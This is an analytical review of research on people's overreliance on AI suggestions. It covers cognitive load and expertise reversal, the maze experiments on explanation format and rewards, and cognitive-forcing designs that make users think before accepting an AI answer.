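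The benefits also tend to come later. A difficulty can lower performance during practice and still improve memory weeks afterward. That tradeoff makes sense for a medical student who will see many similar cases, but not for a patient who needs to know today whether the AI is right.

### When detail becomes overload

Chen and colleagues argue that a difficulty stops being desirable when the learner has too little working memory left to deal with it. In one set of experiments, primary school students learned to read a bus timetable. Some studied a worked example, which shows a problem with its full solution, and then solved a problem themselves, while others studied two worked examples. In the first two experiments, the students who only studied examples did better, although testing usually has the advantage. For young children, a timetable has many interacting parts, and solving a problem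 probably demanded more than they could handle.

Overloaded people can cope by simplifying. *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect* describes students who learn by rote because they can't hold all the parts of an idea in mind at once. Someone overloaded by an AI explanation could similarly skip the reasoning and accept the conclusion.

If this is right, the benefit of an explanation should rise and then fall as it gets more detailed, and it should start falling sooner on tasks that leave less spare capacity. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI answer is wrong and its explanation makes *n* points that the reader must consider together. For a reader who can handle them all, each point gives an independent 30% chance of noticing the mistake, so the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. A reader who can't handle them all gives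 up and accepts the answer. On a light task, equal numbers of readers can handle at most three, four, five and six points. On a demanding task, the limits are one, two, three and four.

| Points in the explanation | Mistakes caught, light task | Mistakes caught, demanding task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 38% |
| 3 | 66% | 33% |
| 4 | 57% | 19% |
| 5 | 42% | 0% |
| 6 | 22% | 0% |

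Three points work best on the light task and two on the demanding one. Adding points helps at first because a capable reader gets more chances to notice the mistake. Beyond the best number, adding points hurts because each one helps less than the one before while more readers give up.

Real readers may not give up so completely; they could consider two points and ignore the rest, which would make the decline less steep. De Jong describes a study in which students given much less study time learned just as much, perhaps because they ignored distracting material.

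The decline also depends on the points interacting. If a reader can check each one separately, a long explanation, like a vocabulary list, takes time to read but need not overload anyone. A designer could reduce the load without removing any information by splitting a six-part argument into six separate checks, each with its own evidence. Word count is therefore a poor guide to cognitive load, although it may still be a reasonable guide to reading time.

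### Novices and experts

The best amount of detail also depends on what the reader knows. Extra guidance often helps beginners but helps people with more knowledge less, and can hinder them. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. In an early experiment, technical apprentices studied engineering diagrams with or without written explanations. The explanations helped at first but lost their advantage after training, while the diagrams alone worked increasingly well.

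Students can also stop needing the reasons behind a solution. *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect* reviews an experiment that compared worked examples giving only the steps with examples that also gave the reason for each step. The two kinds worked equally well at first. After two practice sessions, students who had switched from examples with reasons to examples without them did better than students who kept getting the reasons.

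These findings suggest that adding explanation doesn't always increase a reader's mental load. A novice looking at an unexplained diagram has to guess what the symbols mean and how they relate. A written explanation takes effort to read but can remove more work than it adds. An expert already knows the connections, so reading the text and matching it to that knowledge takes effort without providing anything new.

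A novice and an expert may thus need different explanations of the same AI answer. Suppose an AI tool predicts that a program will fail when two users save a file at the same time. Experts can handle more detail but usually need less, so an experienced programmer may need only the name of the fault and a line number. A beginner needs to understand the fault and how the two saves collide before the line number is useful. Because beginners can handle fewer new ideas at once, the longer explanation should introduce them one at a time.

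The evidence for expertise reversal is broad. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports that a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, supported the effect. In a smaller experiment with 93 students, *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) found the effect when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it. Checking an AI answer is more like applying knowledge than remembering it, but neither test asked students to detect a false explanation.

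Motivation, as well as overload, may explain part of the effect. Learning and the Brain suggests that unnecessary help can make experts feel less independent, while support makes novices feel more competent. If so, experts might dislike a long AI explanation and stop reading even when they have plenty of working memory left.

### Who claims that detail helps?

Researchers who favor fuller AI explanations qualify their support. *Engaging with AI* predicted that explanations would make people more critical of AI suggestions and would work best with a "balanced" information load. It links a moderate load to critical engagement, but the display with the supposedly moderate load had the second-highest load score of the study's six displays.

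That score also differs from cognitive load as Sweller and colleagues define it. For written explanations, the researchers calculated the score from the length of the text, without considering what the reader knew. Sweller and colleagues call measures of complexity that ignore knowledge "largely useless". The written explanations also weren't very detailed, so the results can't show much about long ones. The researchers instructed the language model to be very concise and to leave out the ingredients, and the explanation they give as an example says only that one meal has fewer carbohydrates, which matters for blood sugar.

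Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a claim about length in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They suggest that people might process a longer output more deeply than a direct answer, but note that it takes more reading time and working memory. They therefore predicted that medium-length outputs would work best, and these did when the AI was wrong. They based this prediction partly on a study of note-taking in which people preferred more AI help but got better test results with an intermediate amount. They acknowledge that the earlier work measured engagement, which may not be the same as critical thinking.

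Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) call for a different kind of detail in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*. They discuss an AI system that recommends changing a patient's medication dose. It might show that age contributed +0.12 to the recommendation and kidney function +0.15. They argue that practitioners need to know why the change makes medical sense for this patient, and that a system should manage the flow of information so that people can follow it. A list of fifty contributions would be more detailed than a paragraph of medical reasoning but probably less useful.

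None of these papers defends detail without limits. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, even reports higher mental demand with its most detailed explanations. The disagreement with the cost–benefit argument is therefore only about whether people with spare capacity will use details that don't make checking easier.

### Where the two arguments disagree

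Comparing the predictions requires separating task difficulty from spare mental capacity. A large maze is hard because the search is long, but a person following one path has little to remember. An obvious book review is easy to judge, but someone doing so during a phone call may have no capacity left.

| Task and spare capacity | Cost–benefit argument | Cognitive-load argument | Do they agree? |
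|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, plenty to spare | Detail matters little because people can check without it | Detail is manageable but has little to add | Yes |
| Easy, little to spare | Keep it short, because even a small effort may put people off | Keep it short, because detail may overload them | Yes |
| Hard, plenty to spare | Give whatever makes checking easiest and leave out the rest | Give more detail as long as it offers something to test | Only if the detail makes checking easier |
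| Hard, little to spare | Make checking as easy as possible, or increase the reward | Reduce what people must consider together; a reward won't create capacity | On simplicity, but not on rewards |

When a task is hard and people have working memory to spare, both arguments support quoting two lease clauses rather than one, because the extra clause lets people find the mistake with little effort. Their predictions differ for a page of relevant reasoning that takes as long to check as the original problem. The cost–benefit argument implies that people will skip it, while the cognitive-load argument implies that at least some will read it and become more critical. An experiment to test this would need to add relevant detail while keeping the effort of checking constant, and confirm that participants still had working memory to spare.

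Varying the reward is another way to tell the cost–benefit and cognitive-load arguments apart. Vasconcelos and colleagues observe that people rarely choose a suggested automatic reply to an important email to their boss. The stakes make checking worthwhile, and a short email is easy to hold in mind. If the same people had to check a ten-part argument while monitoring several alarms, the cost–benefit argument implies that enough money would still make them try, while the cognitive-load argument implies that trying harder would not help much once their working memory was full. An experiment to test this would have to limit time and prevent note-taking, because well-paid participants could otherwise write the ten parts down and work through them one by one.

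## The maze experiments on task difficulty and explanation difficulty

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the cost–benefit argument in five experiments, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. The researchers varied the size of the mazes, the form of the explanations and the pay, so they could change the effort of checking separately from the reward for it. On the largest mazes, drawing the path on the maze greatly reduced overreliance on the AI, but describing the same path in words did not.

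### The task

Each maze had four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. Participants chose an exit after seeing the AI's suggestion. Easy mazes measured 10 × 10 cells, medium ones 25 × 25 and hard ones 50 × 50. The researchers wanted more than two possible answers because someone guessing on a yes-or-no question would match a wrong AI half the time, which would look like overreliance. With four exits, a guesser would match it only 25% of the time.

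Six online workers first tried the mazes without help. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and dropped any medium or hard maze that all six solved. People working alone got 83.5% of the pilot mazes right, so the researchers set the AI's accuracy to 80%. The AI was a script with prepared answers. In its wrong answers, the path to the exit went through a wall.

Participants practiced alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they were right. In the main phase they got no feedback. The researchers also called the AI's answers "suggestions", never mentioned its accuracy, and avoided describing it like a person. They hoped to keep trust constant, so that any change in overreliance would come from effort or reward. In pilot experiments, details as small as a progress bar or a name for the AI changed the results, so the findings may not hold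 for a product with a more conversational or informative display.

### How to read the estimates

The researchers report most of their results as coefficients, such as 1.74 and 41.7. In an appendix to *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, the earlier version of the research, Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a logistic model whose estimates closely match the later ones. The coefficients are therefore differences in log-odds, not percentage points. The odds of overreliance are the chance of accepting a wrong answer divided by the chance of rejecting it, so someone who accepts two out of three wrong answers has odds of 2. A coefficient of 1.74 means that the odds in one condition are about 5.7 (e^1.74) times the odds in the other.

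How much the same coefficient changes the rate at which people accept wrong answers depends on their starting rate. Dividing the odds by 5.7 lowers one person's rate from 67% to 26%, but another's from 10% to 2%.

In the table, a positive number means more overreliance in the condition named first. Under the researchers' model, each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true difference. If an interval includes zero, the data aren't enough to tell which condition had more overreliance.

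| Study | Comparison | Difference in log-odds (95% interval) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium vs. easy mazes, answer only | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | 53 |
| 1 | Answer only vs. highlights, easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
| 1 | Answer only vs. highlights, medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| 1 | Answer only vs. highlights, hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
| 2 | Written directions vs. highlights, medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
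| 2 | Written directions vs. highlights, hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
| 3 | Answer only vs. path cut off at the wall, hard | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) | 28 |
| 3 | Highlights vs. path cut off at the wall, hard | 1.48 (−0.49 to 3.60) | 4.4 |
| 3 | Answer only vs. path recolored after the wall, hard | 41.7 (5.1 to 153.8) | not meaningful |
| 4 | Bonus of $0.01 vs. $0.50, hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |
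| 4 | Answer only vs. highlights, hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 12 |

### Larger mazes

In the first study, 170 of the 340 participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the other 170 also saw its path highlighted on the maze. Half of each group did 30 easy and medium mazes, and the AI was wrong on six. The other half did 15 hard mazes, fewer because hard mazes took longer, and the AI was wrong on three.

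The appendix to the earlier version gives enough of the model's coefficients to estimate how often a typical participant accepted a wrong answer on a typical maze. The raw group averages would differ somewhat from these estimates.

| Mazes | Answer only | Answer and highlighted path |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Medium | 20% | 9% |
| Hard | 67% | 27% |

Without an explanation, overreliance rose steeply with the size of the maze. The researchers attribute this to the growing effort of checking, but the AI's accuracy relative to people's changed too. People working alone scored 83.5% on average across all three sizes. They were more accurate than the AI on easy mazes but may well have been less accurate on hard ones. If so, deferring to the AI on a hard maze could be reasonable even for someone who didn't mind checking.

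Highlights made no difference on easy mazes, as the researchers predicted, but there was hardly any overreliance for them to reduce. The researchers see this as a replication of earlier experiments in which explanations failed to help. The resemblance is weak, because people in some of those experiments, such as the meal study, accepted many wrong answers. The easy mazes show that people can reject an obviously wrong answer without an explanation, but not why explanations failed where overreliance was common.

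The researchers also predicted that highlights would help on medium mazes, but they did not find this. Their best estimate is that highlights roughly halved overreliance, but the interval allows for a small increase. They suggest that the medium mazes weren't hard enough. However, they never directly tested whether highlights helped more on hard mazes than on medium ones, and the two intervals overlap widely. Measured in odds, highlights may have helped about equally at both sizes. The comparison is even less certain because different people did the hard mazes, with half as many wrong answers per person.

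The researchers also predicted that the effect of highlights on hard mazes would depend on a person's Need for Cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking, but they found no clear evidence of this (the estimate was 0.35, with an interval from −0.76 to 1.49). In an unplanned analysis of the medium mazes, highlights made less difference to people who enjoy effortful thinking, perhaps because those people checked anyway. Another unplanned analysis found that highlights made people more accurate on hard mazes, a benefit that few earlier experiments had shown for any explanation.

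The results of Vasconcelos and colleagues are evidence against their suggestion that designers might reduce overreliance by making tasks harder. Highlights reduced overreliance most clearly on hard mazes, but a typical participant with highlights still accepted 27% of wrong answers there, compared with 20% on medium mazes with no explanation.

### The same path in words

For the second study, the researchers recruited another 170 people and showed them the AI's path as a list of moves beside the maze (left, up, right, up and so on). They compared this group with the people who saw highlights in the first study. On medium and hard mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about five times as high with written directions as with highlights. On hard mazes, that corresponds to a typical acceptance rate of about 65% for wrong answers, almost the same as with no explanation.

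The list and the highlights describe the same path in roughly equal detail, but the list takes more effort to read and check. With highlights, a person follows a line and looks for a wall. With the list, they have to turn each word into a step, find the right cell and then return to their place in the text. The study is therefore good evidence for making explanations easy to check, but it doesn't show that an explanation with less information would work better.

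The result also fits both rival arguments. Following the list takes effort, which may put people off. People must also keep their place in two displays at once, which takes up working memory. Cognitive load theorists would call this extraneous load, and they too would expect the highlights to work better.

The researchers recruited the written-directions group separately instead of randomly assigning people to one form or the other. They used the same recruitment rules for both groups, and the difference between the groups is large, so the lack of random assignment probably doesn't explain all of it.

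Written directions also didn't make people overrely on the AI more than the answer alone did. This counts against the idea that any explanation makes people trust an AI more. But a list of turns has no power to persuade, so the result may not apply to a chatbot's paragraph, which can sound knowledgeable while being wrong.

### Marking the mistake

In the third study, the researchers tried to make mistakes on hard mazes as obvious as possible. In one new display, the highlighted path stopped where it reached a wall, and in the other it continued but turned blue after the wall. They tested the displays on groups of 16 and 15 people, respectively, and compared them with the groups of 85 from the earlier studies. They described the work as exploratory and made no formal predictions.

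Cutting off the path clearly reduced overreliance compared with the answer alone or written directions, but not clearly compared with ordinary highlights. With the blue line, nobody accepted a wrong answer. The coefficient of 41.7 is so large because when a group never makes a certain mistake, its estimated odds of making it are zero, and a logistic model's estimate of the difference can grow almost without limit. The coefficient therefore shows only that the difference was large.

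The overreliance rate of 0% is not conclusive because it comes from 15 people who each saw three wrong answers. If 18% of people would sometimes accept a wrong answer even with the blue line, a group of 15 would still include none of them about one time in 20.

The recolored path contains more information than the ordinary highlight because it also shows where the AI went wrong. Stanford HAI described it as the simplest of the explanations, but it is simple only in that people can check it almost instantly.

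The blue line also appeared only when the AI was wrong. Participants who learned this during practice could reject the answer as soon as they saw blue, without looking for a wall. A program that can color the path this way has already detected the mistake, so it could search for another path instead of showing the wrong answer. The closest realistic case may be a coding assistant that runs a test and shows that its code failed. The test can reveal a mistake that the assistant doesn't know how to fix.

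Even when the AI's mistake is obvious, people still have to find the right answer. A participant who sees the blue line still has three possible exits and an unsolved maze of 2,500 cells, and someone who guesses has a one-in-three chance of being right. Fok and Weld give the example of two people who use an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always let them tell when it is right. Alone, one person gets 80% of the questions right and the other 50%. With the AI, neither ever overrelies, but they reach only 82% and 55%. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it, and it counts correcting a mistake as part of the work of verifying.

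### Paying for correct answers

In the fourth study, 114 people did hard mazes, half of them with highlights. Each correct answer earned one cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Each half had eight mazes, so the larger bonus could double the usual payment of $4.

The 50-cent bonus cut the odds of overreliance by about 60% compared with the one-cent bonus. Someone who accepted 67% of wrong answers at one cent would accept about 44% at 50 cents. People responded to the reward, as the theory predicts, but overreliance remained common even with the larger bonus. Highlights had a larger estimated effect than money, which confirmed the first study's main finding with new participants.

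The researchers pooled people with and without highlights when they analyzed the bonus, so their results can't show whether the bonus works better when checking is easy. Under the cost–benefit argument, it should matter most to people who already find checking almost worthwhile. Each participant saw only four wrong answers in the session, so testing this would have taken many more people or mazes.

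Later studies of rewards have had mixed results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the finding about bonuses on a more realistic task. People judged whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate, some with help from an AI fact-checker. Anyone who completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. The researchers focused on sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence.

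Among people working without help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the fact-checker misjudged. But it did not reduce overreliance among people who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdicts. The regression estimates imply that this group judged roughly 40% of those sentences correctly with or without the bonus. The bonus seems to have made people work harder when they had to find the answer themselves, but not when they were given a plausible explanation.

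The fact-checking study isn't an exact replication of the maze study. Participants in the maze study earned money for every correct answer, while those in the fact-checking study earned a bonus only if they passed an 80% accuracy threshold. Average accuracy was around 70%, so some people may have thought the bonus was out of reach. Checking a chain of written reasoning also takes more work than following a line through a maze, so even a well-designed bonus might have been too small.

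*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know" (2026)* supports the effect of money more directly. In its experiment, participants asked for AI advice less often when money was at stake, and when advice was available, they answered more accurately with money at stake than without it. But asking for advice less often is different from checking it, because people can respond to a reward by doing the task alone.

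In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) deliberately rewarded this choice. Their model resembles the earlier inequality but replaces checking with solving the task alone. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one earns nothing, and solving the task takes effort worth 0.6 pence. Accepting the AI's answer then pays as long as the AI is no more than 10 percentage points less accurate than the person. An extra reward for solving the task correctly can offset the effort. Someone who is right 80% of the time would need an extra 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75 pence, per correct answer.

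The researchers had 180 people classify 30 distorted photographs under one of three payment schemes. One group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they solved the task themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they solved the task themselves, but only when the AI had low confidence. The third scheme reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, while the second encouraged people to pursue the bonus at the expense of good decisions. Participants saw the AI's confidence but no explanations, so the experiment extends the argument about rewards but did not test whether people would check an explanation more carefully.

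### What people would give up for an explanation

The fifth study measured how much people valued explanations, using a version of cognitive effort discounting. It had 76 participants. One half compared highlights on easy and medium mazes, and the other half compared highlights with written directions on medium mazes. The method works as follows:

1. The participant practices with the AI's answer alone and then with an explanation.
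2. The researchers offer a choice between doing a maze with the answer alone for 100 credits and doing one with the explanation for 50.
3. If the participant chooses the explanation, the next offer for that option is lower. If they choose the answer alone, it is higher.
4. After five choices, the offer should be close to the point where both options seem equally good. Subtracting it from 100 gives the value of the explanation.

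For example, someone who accepts the explanation at 50 credits but refuses it at 25 would next get an offer of 37.5.

On medium mazes, people valued highlights at about 25 credits and written directions at about 7, a difference of 18.6 credits (interval 9.5 to 27.8). People in the other group valued highlights at about 27 credits on medium mazes and 10 on easy ones, a difference of 17.0 credits (interval 5.2 to 28.7). Because 100 credits were worth 10 cents on a medium maze and 5 cents on an easy one, this second group valued highlights at only about 2.7 cents on medium mazes and half a cent on easy ones.

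The formula printed in the paper doesn't match the method it describes. Under the formula, someone who accepts the explanation at 50 and again at 25 would next get an offer of 37.5, although the offer should fall. Someone who always chose the explanation would finish at about 33 credits, so no one's measured value could exceed 67. This may be only a misprint, but if the software used the formula as printed, the order of the results would be more trustworthy than the amounts.

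The method also doesn't isolate effort. Participants earned credits only for correct answers, so an explanation that made them more accurate was worth having even if they didn't mind the work. Suppose highlights raise someone's chance of being right from 80% to 98%. That person would earn the same on average from a 100-credit maze without highlights as from a maze worth about 82 credits with them, so they would give up 18 credits for the accuracy alone.

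*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used a more direct measure of what people will pay. Participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid 50 cents for success. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and did the task. Because the bid didn't set the price, people had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth. This method avoids a series of changing offers, but the bids still combine expected success with the wish to avoid effort.

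### From mazes to medical, legal and written answers

The mazes were unusually well suited to explanations. Only one exit had a path to it, so an unbroken path proved that the AI was right. Every wrong answer came with a visible error. On a hard maze, people still had to follow the path closely to find the error, but they needed no special knowledge or judgment beyond recognizing a wall.

Some professional tasks come close to this. If an AI calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight, a nurse can check the arithmetic in a few lines, provided the recommended dose per kilogram comes from a reliable source. But highlighting a shadow on a scan doesn't prove that it's a tumor. In law, as with the tenant's lease, a quoted clause doesn't show whether the AI overlooked another one. Written arguments are even harder to check, because their mistakes are rarely as obvious as a maze path that crosses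 a wall.

Vasconcelos and colleagues compare their maze task to chess, where an AI could justify a move by showing how the game might continue. A player could check that the moves are legal and lead to a good position, but the opponent might reply differently. The sequence therefore supports the AI's move without proving it correct, whereas the path through the maze shows whether the AI's answer is correct.

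Before the maze experiments, the researchers preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version had five, and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. The effects didn't look large, so the researchers stopped early and did not report the figures. They concluded that five paragraphs were still easy to search. In the hard condition, at least 7 of 17 people in one study and 17 of 57 in the other described skimming, scanning or searching when they had only the AI's answer.

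That account is plausible and fits the theory, because highlights can't save much effort if people can find the answer quickly anyway. But the researchers developed it after seeing the results. They also changed their theory from predicting that explanations would add effort on easy tasks to arguing only that explanations wouldn't reduce it. The maze studies then tested the revised theory on new data. A study with much longer documents would show whether the theory also holds for text.

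In a later study, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants judged whether tutors' written praise of students was appropriate. Highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect by itself. Participants did somewhat better with both highlights and written reasons, but in most conditions they were less accurate than the AI alone. As with the highlighted reviews, readers still had to make the judgment themselves, and the written reasons may have helped with that.

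Real users also differ from people paid to solve puzzles for 20 minutes. Some participants enjoyed the mazes, and their mistakes had no serious consequences. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study of clinicians who had no time to examine an explanation for each patient and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. A doctor can't use such evidence to spot a mistake about a particular patient, but can read it once and use it to decide when to check the AI more closely.

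## Experiments that make people work for the explanation

The maze researchers reduced overreliance by making explanations easier to check. Other researchers, having observed that people often skip explanations, have taken the opposite approach and given people more to do. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised to find in their online study, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, that many participants spent little time on the explanation, so a longer text would not have guaranteed more attention.

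Cognitive forcing makes a person think before accepting an AI answer. The method comes from medicine, where doctors may have to go through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis or rule out an alternative. The argument for detailed explanations is that detail gets people to make an effort, and that this effort makes them more critical. If cognitive forcing reduces overreliance, that supports only the second part of the argument.

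### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Buçinca and colleagues tried three forcing designs in their meal experiment. In the first, participants chose an ingredient themselves, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their choice. In the second, they waited 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.

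The forcing designs used the same explanation as the plain display. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognized in the photograph, followed by four substitutes, each with its estimated reduction in carbohydrates and similarity in flavor. When the AI was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates on the plate and suggested replacing something else. A participant could catch this error by comparing the photograph with the list, without studying the numbers.

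The 199 participants answered 12 scored questions with each display they used, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove. Buçinca and colleagues did not publish separate results for the questions the AI got right, but their other averages allow an estimate.

| | No AI | Plain display | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
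| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing cut overreliance by a quarter. With forcing, about half of the people who rejected a wrong suggestion then found the right ingredient, compared with less than a quarter with the plain display. But people with forcing also seem to have rejected more of the AI's right answers, with underreliance rising from about 28% to 33% by this estimate. The published averages are rounded, and a difference this small could be due to chance, but the increase would explain why the total score hardly changed. Out of 12 questions, the average person gained about half a correct answer where the AI was wrong and lost almost as much where it was right.

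Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious each mistake is, as it did for Person A and Person B earlier. When the AI was wrong, even with forcing, people did much worse than those who had never seen its suggestion.

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference between waiting and deciding first, because it averaged about 44 people per display and each person faced three wrong suggestions.

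### Did people feel the effort?

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Their evidence is mainly a correlation between trusting and liking the display more and doing worse when the AI was wrong. The pattern is weaker in the average ratings. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain display (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted them a little less (3.72 against 3.91) and were a little less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but both of these differences could be due to chance.

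Participants rated the task about equally difficult with forcing (2.84) and without it (2.86). If forcing worked by making people think harder, they did not report it. A single question at the end of a block may be too crude to detect a few seconds of extra thought. Forcing may also have changed what people thought about more than how hard they thought.

The researchers also split participants at the median score for Need for Cognition and concluded that forcing helped the high scorers more. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% among high scorers and from 50% to 37% among low scorers, though the second drop was not statistically significant. The difference between the groups is less clear than these figures suggest, because the researchers did not report a direct test of it. When the AI was wrong, correct choices rose nearly as much among low scorers (from 9% to 26%) as among high scorers (from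 8% to 29%). The high scorers gained clearly more only on a stricter measure, which also required the best substitute.

With the plain display, people who scored high on enjoying thought accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions than low scorers did, partly because low scorers more often made some other mistake. High scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the plain display, while low scorers rated both about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest trying stricter forcing on people who don't enjoy thinking hard, since they may need it more without disliking it more than others do.

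### An explanation without an answer

Forcing people to think might make them examine the explanation, or only consult their own knowledge. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) looked for evidence of learning, reasoning that people who think about an explanation should learn something from it.

Their participants saw pairs of meals and judged which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, and each fact came up three times with different meals. The first question tested what people already knew, the second came with help, and the third tested what they had learned. The AI's explanation was a single sentence, for instance that avocados are a significant source of fat.

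In the first experiment, with 251 people, the AI gave its answer and the explanation together. In the second, with 268, people chose for themselves before seeing both. In the third, with 221, they saw only the explanation and had to work out which meal it supported. For comparison, everyone also answered some questions without AI help. After some of these they learned only whether they were right, and after others they also got the explanatory sentence.

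Gajos and Mamykina scored improvement as a share of the possible gain. Someone who goes from 50% correct to 67% gains 17 of a possible 50 percentage points, which counts as 0.34. If the score falls, the formula divides the loss by the starting score instead.

| AI help | Gain while helped | Later gain (learning) | Learning from right/wrong feedback only | Learning from feedback plus explanation |
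|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own choice, then answer and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without an answer | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's choices at the time. But only one, which made people draw their own conclusion, taught them more than being told "correct" or "not quite". It taught them about as much as an explanation that followed their own answer. The researchers repeated the third experiment with new participants and found the same pattern.

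The second design's failure is especially informative because deciding first was one of the forcing designs in the meal experiment, yet here it did not lead people to learn from the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that deciding first may reduce overreliance by making people reflect on their own knowledge and trust it more, without combining it with what the AI tells them. If so, overreliance can fall without people reading the explanation more critically.

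These experiments also separate effort from detail. People who learned and people who didn't saw the same kind of one-sentence explanation, but they differed in whether they had to use it. Supporters of detailed explanations can take the result as evidence that engagement matters, but a longer explanation would not have forced anyone to make a decision.

The AI was always right, so these experiments can't show whether people who see only an explanation catch more of an AI's mistakes. A false explanation might mislead them more because they take it in. Green arrows also pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the answer in the other AI conditions, which may have drawn extra attention to the explanation. People high in Need for Cognition learned more from the explanation alone than others (0.39 against 0.26), although the two groups learned about equally from ordinary feedback.

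### Part of an explanation

Leaving out the answer or part of the explanation can make people finish the reasoning themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations in two experiments. Participants received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. In the first experiment, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network whose connections have different lengths. In the second, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar in short texts.

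Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with the suggestion alone, but full explanations reduced it more. If filling in gaps were what made people critical, partial explanations should have reduced overreliance more than full ones.

A small example shows why they might not. Suppose an AI recommends driving from A to E through B and D, on roads of 4, 3 and 5 kilometers, 12 in total. The route through C and D is better, with roads of 2, 4 and 5 kilometers, 11 in total.

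A full explanation would show the whole recommended route with its distances. The driver could add them up in seconds and then look for a shorter route. Since both routes end with the road from D to E, the driver only has to compare two ways of reaching D, one of 7 kilometers and one of 6. A partial explanation might show only the road from A to B, so the driver would have to work out the rest of the AI's route before comparing it with another. That takes more effort, but much of it goes into reconstructing the suggestion instead of testing it.

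As in the imagined maze with three exits, even the full explanation doesn't prove that the route is the shortest. In the spelling and grammar task, by contrast, readers can usually judge each correction separately, though they may not be able to judge one that depends on a grammar rule they are unsure of.

The result therefore supports giving more detail, at least where the detail is part of the solution and people can test it. It supports the cost–benefit argument equally well. The two arguments disagree about detail that takes a lot of work and saves none, and these experiments don't support either side on that point.

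It is also unclear whether partial explanations worked by forcing people to think. They gave people more information than no explanation and less than a full one, and that difference alone could have produced the intermediate result. To test this, an experimenter could give all participants the same partial explanation and require only half of the participants to complete it before answering.

What an explanation leaves out also matters. The maze path that stopped at a wall was incomplete too, but it stopped exactly where the AI had gone wrong. Hiding a random half of a path would not have that advantage.

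The researchers also examined task difficulty and Need for Cognition. People high in Need for Cognition benefited more from the explanations and so performed better, whereas the maze experiments had found no clear effect of this trait on hard mazes. The researchers conclude that experimenters too often overlook task difficulty and should compare explanations across easier and harder tasks. This advice is especially sensible for partial explanations, because finding the missing piece takes a moment on a short route but may be most of the original problem on a long one.

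### Which questions make people notice mistakes

People can also misdirect their effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared different questions about the same AI output. The 214 participants reviewed AI drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Each draft came with the plan the AI had followed, which usually had six steps. The researchers had put a mistake into three of the plans (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), and each of those drafts repeated its plan's mistake.

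Participants rated how ready the work was before and after answering the forcing question. One group had to pick a step and say what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. Another had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed.

Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing cognitive load. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably have picked the less effective one.

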